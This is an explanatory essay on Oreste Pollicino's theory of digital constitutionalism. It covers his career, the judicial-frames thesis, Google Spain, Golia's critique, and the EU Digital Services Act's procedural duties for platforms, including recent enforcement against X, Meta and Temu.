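# Oreste Pollicino on digital constitutionalism and EU regulation of AI

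## Who is Oreste Pollicino, and what does digital constitutionalism mean?

Oreste Pollicino is an Italian professor of constitutional law and AI regulation at Bocconi University in Milan. He is a leading proponent of digital constitutionalism, the view that constitutional limits on power, above all fundamental rights, must apply to whoever holds power in digital life, public or private. Constitutions have long limited a ministry's power to censor a newspaper. Pollicino wants comparable limits on companies that run social networks or search engines because, in his view, they now govern how people exercise their rights.

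### Career, books and public posts

Pollicino came to technology law through the study of European courts. Bocconi University's *Curriculum vitae. Prof. Oreste Pollicino* records a law thesis on privacy at Messina in 1999. He then wrote a master's thesis in Bruges on how the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reasons about equality, and completed a doctorate in Milan on sex discrimination in European law. He became associate professor of comparative law at Bocconi in 2007 and full professor of constitutional and media law in 2016. Bocconi University's *Oreste Pollicino* now lists "AI regulation" in his title in place of media law. He also presides over the Centre on Digital Constitutionalism and Policy (DICOPO) in Brussels.

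According to the same page, he has written or edited more than 40 books and published more than 300 articles and chapters. The focus of his main works shifted from relations between courts to the power of platforms and algorithms.

| Year | Book | Written or edited with | What it argues or collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *The Interaction between Europe's Legal Systems* | Giuseppe Martinico | How courts create supranational law by responding to one another's rulings |
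| 2013 | *Modeling the Liability of Internet Service Providers* | Ernesto Apa | A constitutional reading of the Italian prosecution of Google executives over a video that users had uploaded |
| 2016 | *The Internet and Constitutional Law* (edited) | Graziella Romeo | Papers from a 2014 Bocconi conference on how judges protect rights online |
| 2020 | *Disinformation and Hate Speech* | Giovanni Pitruzzella | The limits of free speech from a European constitutional perspective |
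| 2021 | *Judicial Protection of Fundamental Rights on the Internet* | None | How courts' assumptions about the internet shape the protection of speech and privacy in Europe and the United States |
| 2021 | *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society* (edited) | Hans-W. Micklitz, Giovanni De Gregorio and others | Essays on constitutional law where algorithms take or shape decisions |
| 2024 | *Intelligenza artificiale e democrazia* | Pietro Dunn | What AI offers and threatens in a democracy, chiefly through disinformation and discrimination |
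| From 2024 | *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism* (edited) | Giovanni De Gregorio and Peggy Valcke | Forty chapters on principles, particular fields of law and regions of the world |

De Gregorio, Pollicino and Valcke's *The Oxford handbook of digital constitutionalism* (2024) has come out online one chapter at a time. The law bookseller Wildy lists the print edition for December 2026 on its page *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*. Bocconi dates the handbook to 2023, which is too early.

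Pollicino has held several public posts relevant to these writings. The European Commission appointed him to its expert group on fake news in 2017, and in 2021 made him "honest broker" for the negotiation of the EU's code of practice on disinformation. In 2020, Italy chose him for the management board of the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), which advises the EU on fundamental rights but cannot make rules or decide cases. The board sets the agency's priorities and budget and appoints its director. Its national members are independent, as the FRA's *Management Board* explains, so Pollicino did not represent the Italian government. He served until 2025 and was also on the smaller executive board for part of that time. Emanuele Bilotti, a professor of private law in Rome, has held Italy's seat since November 2025, according to the FRA's *Management Board Members* (2025).

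Also in 2020, Italy appointed Pollicino as an independent expert to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative on AI policy. Bocconi still lists him as the partnership's Italian member. The partnership has since become a joint venture with the AI work of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*. Pollicino has also sat on the Council of Europe's former committee on AI and in the EU plenary for the first code of practice on general-purpose AI. Bocconi University's *Bocconi legal scholar appointed Coordinator* reports that he coordinates a committee in Italy that supports the application of the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk.

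He also has a professional stake in this field. SDA Bocconi's *Oreste Pollicino*, a profile from the university's business school, lists him as co-founder of the law firm DigitalMediaLaws, along with dozens of his newspaper columns, most of them in the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. MediaLaws' *Oreste Pollicino*, from the law journal he edits, lists him as an adviser to Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency and president of the publisher Class Editori. AI Week's *Oreste Pollicino* mentions a consultancy, Pollicino AIdvisory.

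### Whom constitutional rights bind

A constitution divides public power among institutions and limits each of them. In *Constitutionalism in the Digital Age*, Edoardo Celeste traces the doctrine behind it, constitutionalism, to the early nineteenth century, when it arose against absolute monarchy and popular despotism. The doctrine required a written text that stood above the rulers and was both the source and the limit of their power. It also required that no single person or body make the laws, carry them out and judge cases under them. It later came to include democracy and a growing list of fundamental rights.

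Those rights traditionally bind the state because only the state may lawfully use force. It can imprison people, tax them and forbid what they do, and they cannot simply switch to another state. Private persons lack these powers and have freedoms of their own, including the freedom to choose whom they deal with. A writer can invoke freedom of expression against a ministry that bans an article, but ordinarily not against a newspaper that declines to print it, and the editor can claim the same freedom. Lawyers call the relation between state and individual vertical, and the relation between private parties horizontal.

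Fundamental rights normally apply only against the state. A right has horizontal effect when it also applies between private parties. In *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2022), Giovanni De Gregorio, a legal scholar at the Católica Global School of Law in Lisbon and a regular co-author of Pollicino's, names two ways for constitutional values to reach private relations. A court may apply the right itself in a dispute between private parties, or a legislature may write the right's content into ordinary law. Data protection statutes are an example of the second, since they give people enforceable claims against companies that hold their data. In the United States, courts largely cannot apply constitutional rights between private parties. Pollicino explains in *The quadrangular shape of the geometry of digital power(s)* (2023) that, under the state action doctrine, people can invoke the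 federal Bill of Rights only against public authorities. He traces this rule to the weight American constitutional thought gives to individual liberty and private autonomy.

Europe has two catalogues of rights, each with its own court. The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Individuals who have used up their remedies at home can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but only against a state. A dispute between private parties can therefore reach the court only as a complaint that the state protected one side too little or burdened the other too much. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), somebody had placed a dating advertisement online in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the service provider identify the culprit. The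 court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life by leaving this gap.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, or EU Charter, became binding in 2009. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets it, most often because a national court has paused a case to ask a question. The Luxembourg court is important for Pollicino's subject because it can strike down EU legislation and because companies can be parties to its cases. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that required telecoms firms to store data about their customers' communications. Companies can be parties because the questions come out of ordinary lawsuits, as in *Google Spain* the same year, where Google was a party. The EU Charter has a right to the protection of personal data separate from the right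 to private life, whereas the Strasbourg court has had to develop data protection out of the Convention's article on private life.

### The 2024 definition

De Gregorio and Pollicino (2024), in their essay *Digital Constitutionalism*, define the subject as the "articulation of limits on the exercise of power in a networked society", with particular attention to fundamental rights. De Gregorio had used almost the same phrase in the 2022 book and credited it to Claudia Padovani and Mauro Santaniello, who published on the subject in 2018.

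The definition does not specify who holds power, so it covers a public office that lets an algorithm decide on benefits as well as a social network. In the essay, De Gregorio and Pollicino discuss overreach by both states and corporations. Their method is conservative in that they want to reinterpret the principles of modern constitutionalism for new circumstances rather than replace them. For instance, the old requirement that an authority give reasons for its decisions can also apply to a platform that deletes a user's post. Some principles will be harder to adapt. The separation of powers, for example, presupposes institutions that a constitution has set up and can divide, and Amazon was not set up by a constitution. The definition leaves open which principles can be adapted and how.

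It also involves two claims that need separate support. The descriptive claim is that power has moved to companies. De Gregorio and Pollicino point out that online platforms regulate speech and resolve disputes, as public authorities traditionally did, and that during the pandemic people depended on private services to work, study and keep in touch. They put the claim more carefully, saying that public authorities now share power they used to hold more exclusively. They add that European lawmakers have contributed to the trend by making platforms more responsible for moderating content, so states assigned some of this private power.

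Examples of influence do not measure how far the shift has gone, which is a factual matter. A state can still fine or block a platform, which has no such power over the state. Pollicino partly acknowledges this in the 2023 article, where he observes that states have proved able to "hyper-regulate" cyberspace.

The normative claim is that this power must be limited, through checks and balances and effective protection of rights. De Gregorio and Pollicino also want civil society, governments and companies to take part in making the rules together. None of this follows from the descriptive claim alone, since someone could agree that a few firms dominate public debate and still prefer to deal with them through competition or consumer law, leaving constitutions to govern the state. Pollicino connects the two claims through a view of what constitutions are for. In his *Foreword* to De Gregorio's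 book, he writes that constitutionalism has "a congenital mission of limiting power". Much of the disagreement over his work is about whether that mission extends to any company that acquires enough power, or only to a body that commands force and that nobody can leave. On the narrower view, a dominant platform is still a serious problem, but of a different kind.

### Celeste's and De Gregorio's versions

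Other scholars had used "digital constitutionalism" and similar terms for different projects. Celeste's survey of them includes Paul Berman, who wanted US constitutional law itself to apply to private actors online. Nicolas Suzor wanted ordinary statutes, informed by constitutional values, to hold companies to minimum guarantees when they write their own rules. Vagias Karavas hoped that online communities would develop constitutional norms from below, with as little state help as possible.

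Celeste defines digital constitutionalism as an ideology that aims to protect fundamental rights and balance powers in the digital environment. He distinguishes it from constitutionalisation, the process of putting those aims into effect. His account grew out of a doctoral thesis on internet bills of rights, the mostly non-binding declarations that set out rights for the online world, and this background shapes where he looks for constitutional norms. He thinks states, international bodies, civil society and technology companies each supply fragments of these norms, with no single framer, and that the fragments make sense only when read together. Like De Gregorio and Pollicino, he regards the result as an evolution of constitutionalism rather than a revolution.

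De Gregorio mainly studies a change in EU policy. His article *The Rise of Digital Constitutionalism in the European Union* (2020) divides it into three phases. In the first, digital liberalism, the EU regulated lightly at the end of the 1990s to avoid stunting a young market. In the second, judicial activism, the Court of Justice could use the EU Charter as a bill of rights and began to put fundamental rights ahead of economic freedoms. In the third, digital constitutionalism, legislators wrote the court's rulings into statutes and set limits on platforms. Digital constitutionalism is therefore the name of a period in EU law as well as a theory about power.

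Pollicino adopts this sequence in the 2023 article, and the two men share so much, including the 2024 definition, that they differ only in emphasis. Pollicino starts with judges. In the 2021 book he compares how courts in Europe and the United States reason about the internet, and in the 2023 article he goes on to ask how companies became powers and which procedures could restrain them.

Pollicino differs more from Celeste. For Celeste, a company's own rules can be part of the emerging constitutional order, and De Gregorio likewise treats Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, as a path of constitutionalisation outside the state. Pollicino writes about corporate rule-making mainly as a power that needs limits, and he looks to courts and legislatures to set them.

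## Why does Pollicino hold that constitutional law must reach private companies?

Pollicino came to the subject of private companies through his study of courts. In *Judicial Protection of Fundamental Rights on the Internet*, Pollicino (2021) discusses private power fully only in the last of five chapters. In *The Impact of Internet on Fundamental Rights*, an extract from the book, he gives two reasons why the internet enlarged the role of courts. First, technology outpaces legislation, and politicians sometimes prefer to leave hard choices to judges. Second, the network crosses borders, so courts have had to decide whether local law applies to it at all.

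In the 2023 article, Pollicino puts the companies at the centre and analyses digital power under four headings: space, values, actors and remedies. Space concerns whether territorial law can govern a network without borders. Values are the rights that a legal order ranks highest. The actors are the companies, and the remedies are the ways constitutional law can limit them. He calls this a quadrangle, building on the American scholar Jack Balkin's description of free speech as a triangle of states, users and platforms.

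The argument moves from actors to values to remedies. Early enthusiasts such as John Perry Barlow, who issued a declaration of the independence of cyberspace in 1996, expected users to govern themselves online, beyond the reach of any state. States regulated the internet anyway, and companies gained much of the control that Barlow had expected users to have. How strongly a legal order resists those companies depends on its values. American law puts free speech first, while European law weighs it equally against other rights and gives data protection special standing. Light regulation let the companies become powerful, and constitutional law now needs tools to limit them. This scheme organizes the material more than it proves anything. The case for constitutional limits depends on the actors and the remedies, but Pollicino's most distinctive idea, the judicial frame, belongs under values.

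### Judicial frames

A judicial frame is a court's set of assumptions about a technology. These assumptions often enter the court's reasoning through metaphors. Morelli and Pollicino (2020), in *Metaphors, Judicial Frames, and Fundamental Rights in Cyberspace*, take the idea from cognitive linguistics, where George Lakoff and Mark Johnson had treated metaphor as part of thinking rather than ornament. In one of their examples, an email resembles a sealed letter from the sender's point of view, which they call internal, and a court that adopts this view will tend to give the email a letter's privacy. From the external point of view, which considers how the network operates, the same email is a series of copies that providers pass along, and a court may conclude that the protection of letters does not apply.

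The US Supreme Court faced this choice long before the internet, in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Federal agents had tapped telephones without a warrant. The majority found no search, because nobody had physically entered a private space. Justice Louis Brandeis, in dissent, considered what a telephone call meant to the people talking and found an intrusion.

Morelli and Pollicino contrast the US Supreme Court's approach to the internet with that of the European Court of Human Rights. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down provisions that made it a crime to send indecent material online to anyone under 18, finding them too vague and too broad. It had accepted stricter rules for radio and television, partly because a warning cannot protect a listener from unexpected content, but internet users at the time had to take several deliberate steps to reach a page. The court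 called the internet a new marketplace of ideas, a metaphor drawn from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 dissent, and presumed that regulating content was more likely to hinder the exchange of ideas than to help it.

In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), readers of an Estonian news portal posted threats and abuse under an article about a ferry company, and the comments stayed online for about six weeks. Estonian courts ordered the portal to pay €320 to the shareholder whom the readers attacked, and the portal complained that this violated its freedom of expression. The Strasbourg court disagreed, stressing that unlawful speech could now spread worldwide in seconds and sometimes remain available indefinitely.

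Morelli and Pollicino call the American frame "digital trust" and the European one "digital distrust". The US Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights both accepted that the internet differs from older media, but the Supreme Court took this as a reason for lighter regulation, while the European court took it as a reason to allow more regulation.

### How well the contrast holds

The two courts were answering different questions. *Reno* was about a criminal statute, and the Supreme Court compared the internet with broadcasting, which American law protects less than print. The Strasbourg court usually compares it with the press, which is strongly protected, so a new medium is more likely to look dangerous by comparison. In *Delfi* the court also had to decide only whether Estonia had gone too far, and it leaves states some latitude on such matters. The European Convention expressly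 permits proportionate restrictions on speech, while the First Amendment contains no such clause. Pollicino discusses this difference between the texts at length, but it makes the effect of the frame hard to isolate. *Olmstead* is better evidence for his thesis, because the judges in that case sat on the same court and read the same constitutional text, yet still disagreed.

The Strasbourg cases are also more mixed than "distrust" suggests. Pollicino traces the court's narrower reading of free speech online to *Editorial Board of Pravoye Delo and Shtekel v. Ukraine* (2011), where the court wrote that the internet poses a higher risk to private life than the press does. But the newspaper won that case, because the court found that Ukrainian law did not adequately protect journalists who reused material from the internet. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the court condemned blocking an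 entire hosting service. Even in *Delfi*, just before the warning about dangers, it described user-generated content as an "unprecedented platform for the exercise of freedom of expression".

Morelli and Pollicino themselves discuss *MTE v. Hungary* (2016), in which the same court, months after *Delfi*, found that Hungary had violated free speech by holding a portal liable for readers' comments. The Hungarian comments were offensive but did not amount to hate speech or incitement. The frame had presumably not changed between the two cases, so the kind of speech explains the different results better. Morelli and Pollicino add that the Court of Justice would probably have decided *Delfi* differently, because EU law limits the liability of such portals.

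*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) complicates the American half of the contrast. It concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined the full range of the laws' applications, but the majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts for a feed. This fits Pollicino's view that American law shelters intermediaries. However, the majority relied on older cases about newspapers and other media, so it protected platforms by stressing continuity, whereas the court in *Reno* had stressed the internet's novelty.

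*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) fits the contrast least. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, applying a less demanding test than in *Reno*. The majority observed that smartphones and streaming had given adolescents access that was unimaginable in the 1990s. Morelli and Pollicino had found it telling that the court repeatedly put free speech above the protection of children, but in *Paxton* it moved towards the reasoning they attribute to the Strasbourg court.

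Frames are therefore a good guide to how judges talk about technology, but they don't reliably predict who wins. The reviewers quoted on the publisher's page for Pollicino's book do not test this point. Edoardo Celeste, in the *European Law Review*, praises the detailed comparisons, and Maria Tzanou, in *EU Law Live*, finds the framework clear and useful.

The criticism of the marketplace metaphor still holds despite these doubts. Holmes wrote in an age of laissez-faire, and in 1997 no company dominated the web. Morelli and Pollicino argue that the metaphor stopped being apt once a few firms controlled the market from which it was drawn. They also point out that readers' time and attention remain scarce however much information is available, so true reports do not necessarily prevail over false ones. Pollicino told Bocconi University that importing the metaphor into Europe, where dignity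 has the place that freedom has in American constitutional thought, "can be very risky".

### How companies became private powers

In 1991 a US federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor of other people's writing, like a newsstand. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened users' posts. A service therefore took a greater legal risk by moderating posts than by doing nothing. Congress removed that risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which broadly shields services from liability both for what users post and for their own decisions to remove it.

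The EU followed in 2000 with the E-Commerce Directive, which gives platforms less protection than Section 230. A hosting service is liable if it knows of unlawful content and fails to remove it, but member states may not require it to monitor everything that users upload. Pollicino finds these choices understandable for their time, because legislators expected many competing online communities and did not want to stifle them. At a hearing in 2023, Justice Elena Kagan called Section 230 a "pre-algorithm statute" in a post-algorithm world.

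The companies then grew, collected vast amounts of data and learned to predict what users would want. Pollicino draws on the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig to explain why this mattered for law. Lessig argued in 1999 that "code is law", meaning that software design regulates conduct much as a statute does. Decisions about what people may do online had begun to pass from legislators to engineers. In Pollicino's account, those decisions passed from the 2010s to machine-learning algorithms that outsiders often cannot inspect. But companies still choose what their algorithms are designed to achieve. Automation makes those choices harder to see and lets companies apply them to billions of posts.

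In *The Geometry of Digital Sovereignty*, a short essay for his university, Pollicino acknowledges that private organizations have long governed others. Sports federations, for example, regulate whole fields of activity. He thinks digital companies differ in their global reach and, above all, in their power over public debate. Press and broadcasting owners have influenced debate too, and he offers no measure for comparing their influence with that of platforms. His point is stronger if it concerns the kind of control, because a large platform not only selects content, as an editor does for one newspaper, but also decides whether millions of people can reach one another.

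### Why competition law is not enough

For years, the main legal check on large companies was competition law, which acts against cartels, abuse of dominance and harmful mergers. Pollicino considers it inadequate because it mostly intervenes after the damage has occurred and because it protects markets and the freedom to do business. A platform could comply fully with competition law and still delete lawful posts without explanation.

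The objection about timing is the weaker of the two because legislators can write economic rules that apply in advance, as the EU did in 2022 with the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms. Competition and fundamental rights also partly overlap. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice let a competition authority consider breaches of data protection law when deciding whether a company has abused its dominance.

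More competition would also give users alternatives, which matters to anyone who thinks constitutional limits should bind only bodies that people cannot leave. But it would not require companies to explain why they removed a post or to let the user contest the decision. Pollicino's argument shows that competition law leaves this gap, but not that only constitutional law can fill it, since consumer law could also require reasons and complaint procedures.

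### The American obstacle and the European opening

In the United States, the state action doctrine stops users from invoking free speech against a platform. PragerU, a conservative media organisation, tried to avoid this limit by arguing that YouTube had become a public forum, like a park or town square. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2020, reasoning that hosting speech is not exclusively a state function, however large YouTube is. Pollicino mistakenly attributes this ruling to the Supreme Court.

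Courts have applied the public forum doctrine to social media only where public officials used their accounts in an official capacity, for example when an official blocked critics. PragerU's supporters could cite *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court described cyberspace as the most important place for exchanging views, but that case concerned a state law, which the Court struck down, that barred registered sex offenders from social media.

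Pollicino does not regret the failure of the public forum argument. If platforms had to meet the standard that binds the American government, they could hardly remove disinformation or other content that is harmful but lawful. Public authorities might also gain some control over spaces that people use for protest. His case against the state action doctrine is therefore limited. He wants rights to bind companies, but not in the same way as they bind a state. *Moody* adds a difficulty because it gives companies their own constitutional argument against statutes that regulate moderation.

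European law leaves more room to apply constitutional rights to private companies because it recognises horizontal effect, the application of rights between private parties. Germany's Constitutional Court laid the basis for this in the *Lüth* case of 1958, about a call to boycott a film, when it held that courts must interpret private law in the light of basic rights. The Court of Justice went further in *Defrenne* (1976), allowing a flight attendant to rely directly on the treaty's equal pay rule against her airline, even though the rule was addressed to member states. In *Egenberger* (2018), it allowed a job applicant to invoke the EU Charter's ban on discrimination in a claim against a church organisation.

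Pollicino admits that the case law on the Charter is "not always entirely transparent". The clearest rulings also concern employment, where one side plainly depends on the other and the right at stake is fairly specific. They do not establish that a user can invoke freedom of expression against a social network, which has freedoms of its own. Such a remedy is possible under European doctrine, but it is not guaranteed.

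### Google Spain

The case that matters most to Pollicino began with two notices in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. In 1998 they announced an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. Spain's data protection authority took no action against the newspaper, which had published them lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links. Google challenged the order in court, and the Spanish judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

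The Court of Justice ruled in 2014, in case C-131/12, that Google was a "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. (Pollicino's article gives the number as 131/14 and calls Google a processor, a party that handles data on someone else's behalf. The distinction matters because the main legal duties fall on controllers.) EU law applied because Google had a Spanish subsidiary that sold advertising alongside the search results. Costeja could therefore ask Google to remove the links from searches for his name, even though the notices stayed online.

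The court reached this result by reading the 1995 Data Protection Directive in the light of Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter, which protect private life and personal data. It held that these rights override, as a rule, both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the person's name. The balance can change if, for example, the person has played a role in public life. Pollicino calls this a "surreptitious" horizontal application because the two Charter rights largely determined what a private company owed to a private person, even though the court never said that the Charter binds search engines.

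Pollicino is right about how much the two rights influenced the ruling, though its formal basis may have been more ordinary than his phrase implies. The directive already imposed duties on private companies, and courts routinely interpret EU legislation in line with the Charter. The duty can therefore be read as coming from the legislature, with the Charter only making it stricter. But the legislation did not dictate the outcome. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, who advised the court on the case, had concluded that a search engine is generally not the controller of personal data on other people's pages.

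He sympathises with the court's aim but sees three drawbacks in leaving the task to judges. Courts displace legislators, who answer to voters and can consider more interests than those of the parties to a case. The European Commission proposed new data protection rules, the GDPR, in 2012, but the EU adopted them only in 2016. In the meantime, judges made choices that Pollicino thinks a parliament should have made.

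Rules also fragment when courts develop them case by case. Although the E-Commerce Directive had not changed, European and national courts began to distinguish active from passive service providers, and a court in Rome introduced a more "sophisticated" type. Each category carried a different level of responsibility, and a company could not be sure in advance which category it would fall into.

Pollicino's main concern about the ruling is that it left Google to weigh one person's wish to be forgotten against other people's right to be informed, with almost complete discretion and no prescribed procedure. The judgment therefore increased the private power it was meant to restrain. This account slightly overstates Google's power, since a person whose request it refuses can turn to the data protection authority or a court. But the ruling gave no comparable route to the publisher of the page or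 its potential readers, so the lack of procedure mainly endangered access to information. This problem also led Pollicino to put procedure at the centre of his later proposals.

### Golia's objection

Golia, who teaches law at Trento, argues in *Critique of digital constitutionalism* (2023) that scholars of digital constitutionalism treat Western liberal constitutionalism as a sound model whose principles only need to be carried over into the digital world. He cites Pollicino's 2021 book as part of this literature, and questions assumptions such as a firm line between public and private, the equation of law with state law, a picture of individuals as rational and free from social pressure, and heavy reliance on courts.

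His opening example is *Lloyd v. Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer advocate, sued on behalf of more than four million people whose data Google had allegedly used without their consent. The UK Supreme Court held that loss of control over data did not by itself justify compensation, and that claimants would have to prove what had happened to each person. A court that looks for an injured individual can easily miss a harm spread thinly over millions of people. Golia thinks privacy campaigners had little answer to the ruling because they shared its underlying assumptions.

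Golia draws his alternative, societal constitutionalism, mainly from the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner. It describes modern society as a set of systems, such as politics, the economy and science, each driven towards power, profit or knowledge. Any of them can harm people even when nobody deliberately abuses power. The remedy is to build limits into each system, under pressure from outside. Golia thinks Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, might let social demands influence a profit-driven company. He also disputes the claim that technology has upset a constitutional balance. In his view, the older order had no such balance and merely hid its absence.

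Part of this criticism does not apply to Pollicino. He does not treat the line between public and private as fixed, since his whole argument is about crossing it, and he warns against relying on courts because of the drawbacks he finds in *Google Spain*. He also accepts that private powers existed before the internet. He does, however, keep the liberal toolkit, which he wants "reconfigured (but not entirely disrupted)".

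Pollicino's best reply concerns who can make companies obey. In his essay on digital sovereignty, he finds Balkin's hope that social media companies will voluntarily support a healthier public debate close to unrealistic, because these companies follow the logic of the market. Golia does not propose leaving companies to regulate themselves either, and gives states a central role in putting pressure on them from outside. To that extent, his alternative depends on the same legislatures and authorities as Pollicino's, but it is less clear about what they should require.

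Golia's point about collective harm is harder to answer. The remedy in *Google Spain* starts with one person's request about one name, and it does not address how a ranking algorithm affects what everybody reads. Pollicino's theory does not rule out limits on such effects, but a court that hears individual complaints is badly placed to set them. A legislature can require a company to examine the effects of its whole system.

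## What rules does Pollicino want for online platforms?

Pollicino wants the law to govern how platforms make decisions about people. A platform that removes someone's post should explain why, hear the person's complaint and submit to outside review. He calls this approach procedural digital constitutionalism. It limits private power more through these duties than through rules about which right prevails in a conflict. In the 2023 article he describes it as the second of two phases of EU legislation, both of which came after a period when the Court of Justice took the lead.

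### From values to procedure

The first phase began with the GDPR of 2016, which treated data protection as a fundamental right, whereas the 1995 directive had focused more on the market. Laws on audiovisual media followed in 2018, copyright in 2019 and terrorist content in 2021. In Pollicino's account, legislators in this phase mainly turned European values, such as privacy and dignity, into rules.

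He sees two drawbacks, fragmentation and isolation. A video service may have to keep copyrighted films off its site under one law, remove terrorist content within an hour of an order under another, and shield children from harmful videos under a third. Several of these laws also leave choices to the member states, so the duties vary from country to country. Pollicino also fears a "fortress Europe" with rules that depend on values Americans rank differently and that the EU may struggle to enforce against American companies.

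The evidence for isolation is mixed. Pollicino notes that California, Brazil and China passed data protection laws modelled partly on the GDPR, which reflects European values more than any other law of that phase. He considers this success more apparent than real. China's law supports his view to some extent, since a government can copy data protection rules without accepting limits on its own power. But the GDPR's spread also shows that a law with strong values can still influence laws elsewhere.

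The second phase began in 2022 with the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on the duties of online intermediaries and platforms. The DSA applies to every kind of illegal content, from hate speech to unsafe toys, and mostly regulates how companies deal with it. It reduces fragmentation only partly, because the earlier laws remain in force and other EU and national laws still determine what is illegal. A post can therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

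Pollicino calls the new approach "due (data) process". In American law, due process means that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. American scholars had already extended the idea to automated decisions, and Pollicino applies it to relations between companies and their users. He warns that rights without a procedure may exist only on paper. His example is the right to be forgotten, which *Google Spain* established without one. Adding more rights also creates more conflicts between them, which someone has to resolve.

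Pollicino thinks procedure needs values behind it. Without them, he writes, it degenerates into "procedural fetishism". But he says little about what should happen when a platform follows the procedure correctly and still reaches a bad decision.

### How the DSA handles a removed post

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a man injured at a demonstration, and a large social network removes it under its own ban on graphic violence. Article 14 requires the network to apply its terms with due regard for fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. If the network had removed the photograph after another user reported it as illegal, Article 16 would also have required it to handle the report carefully and not arbitrarily, and to tell that user what it decided.

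Under Article 17, the network must then give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. It has to name the rule it applied and the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how to challenge the decision.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. Software alone may not decide the complaint, and the network must restore the photograph if the complaint shows that the removal was unjustified. People whose reports the network rejected can complain too.

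If the complaint fails, the user can choose an independent dispute settlement body under Article 21. A national authority certifies these bodies, which charge users little or nothing. The network must take part in good faith and pay the fees if the user wins, but the body's decision does not bind it. The user can also go to court at any stage.

These steps supply much of what Pollicino found missing in *Google Spain*, but they would not cover a case like it. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the DSA defines separately from search engines, so a newspaper still cannot use them when Google removes its article from the results for a person's name. The steps also do not settle whether the photograph should stay online. The network may ban lawful images, and Article 14 requires it to consider free expression but does not specify how much weight to give it.

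A platform can also have a complaint procedure that does not work in practice. In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or submit evidence. Their owner, Meta, later offered changes, which the Commission accepted in November 2026, more than a year after that finding, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

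### Systemic risks

The DSA imposes further duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission supervises these services directly. It added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of such services in August 2026, with ChatGPT listed as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the law by the legal scholar Steve Peers.

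Under Article 34, these companies must examine at least once a year how their services might spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by redesigning a feature or changing how an algorithm recommends posts. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year under Article 37.

Such duties can address harms that individual complaints miss, including the thinly spread ones Golia had in mind. Their weakness is that each company first assesses itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission accused the Chinese shopping platform of doing too little about the risk of sellers offering illegal products. Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of examining its own marketplace. The Commission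 later fined Temu €200 million and accepted its plan for improvement in October 2026, as Euronews reported in *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Self-assessment can therefore work if the regulator has the staff and evidence to reject poor assessments.

### Can procedure cross the Atlantic?

Pollicino expects procedural rules to meet less resistance in the United States than European values do, because due process is already part of American constitutional law. Companies sometimes restrict content because a government has threatened them with heavy fines, and he adds that requiring them to explain their decisions makes this pressure easier to detect, a benefit he says is often overlooked. This should appeal to Americans who worry about state censorship.

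However, under the state action doctrine, American due process does not bind private companies, so a legislature would have to impose the duties by statute. Texas and Florida tried to do so in the laws at issue in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which also required platforms to explain removals to the users affected. Texas required an appeal process as well. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas duties, but another found Florida's duty to explain probably unconstitutional because it burdened the platforms' own speech. The Supreme Court did not settle the disagreement. American legislators evidently find such procedures attractive, as Pollicino would expect, but the First Amendment may still block them.

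The DSA has met strong opposition. In December 2025 the Commission imposed the first fine under the law, €120 million, on the social network X. It objected that users could buy blue check marks, which others could mistake for proof of identity, and that X provided poor access to data for researchers and to information about advertisements. None of these charges required X to remove a post. US officials have nevertheless called the law censorship, and later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed it, from entering the United States.

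X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking the EU's General Court, the court below the Court of Justice, to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice applied to support them. The department argues in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that the Commission exceeded its jurisdiction and ignored the legal separation between a company and its owner. In the Associated Press report *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), a Commission spokesman answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

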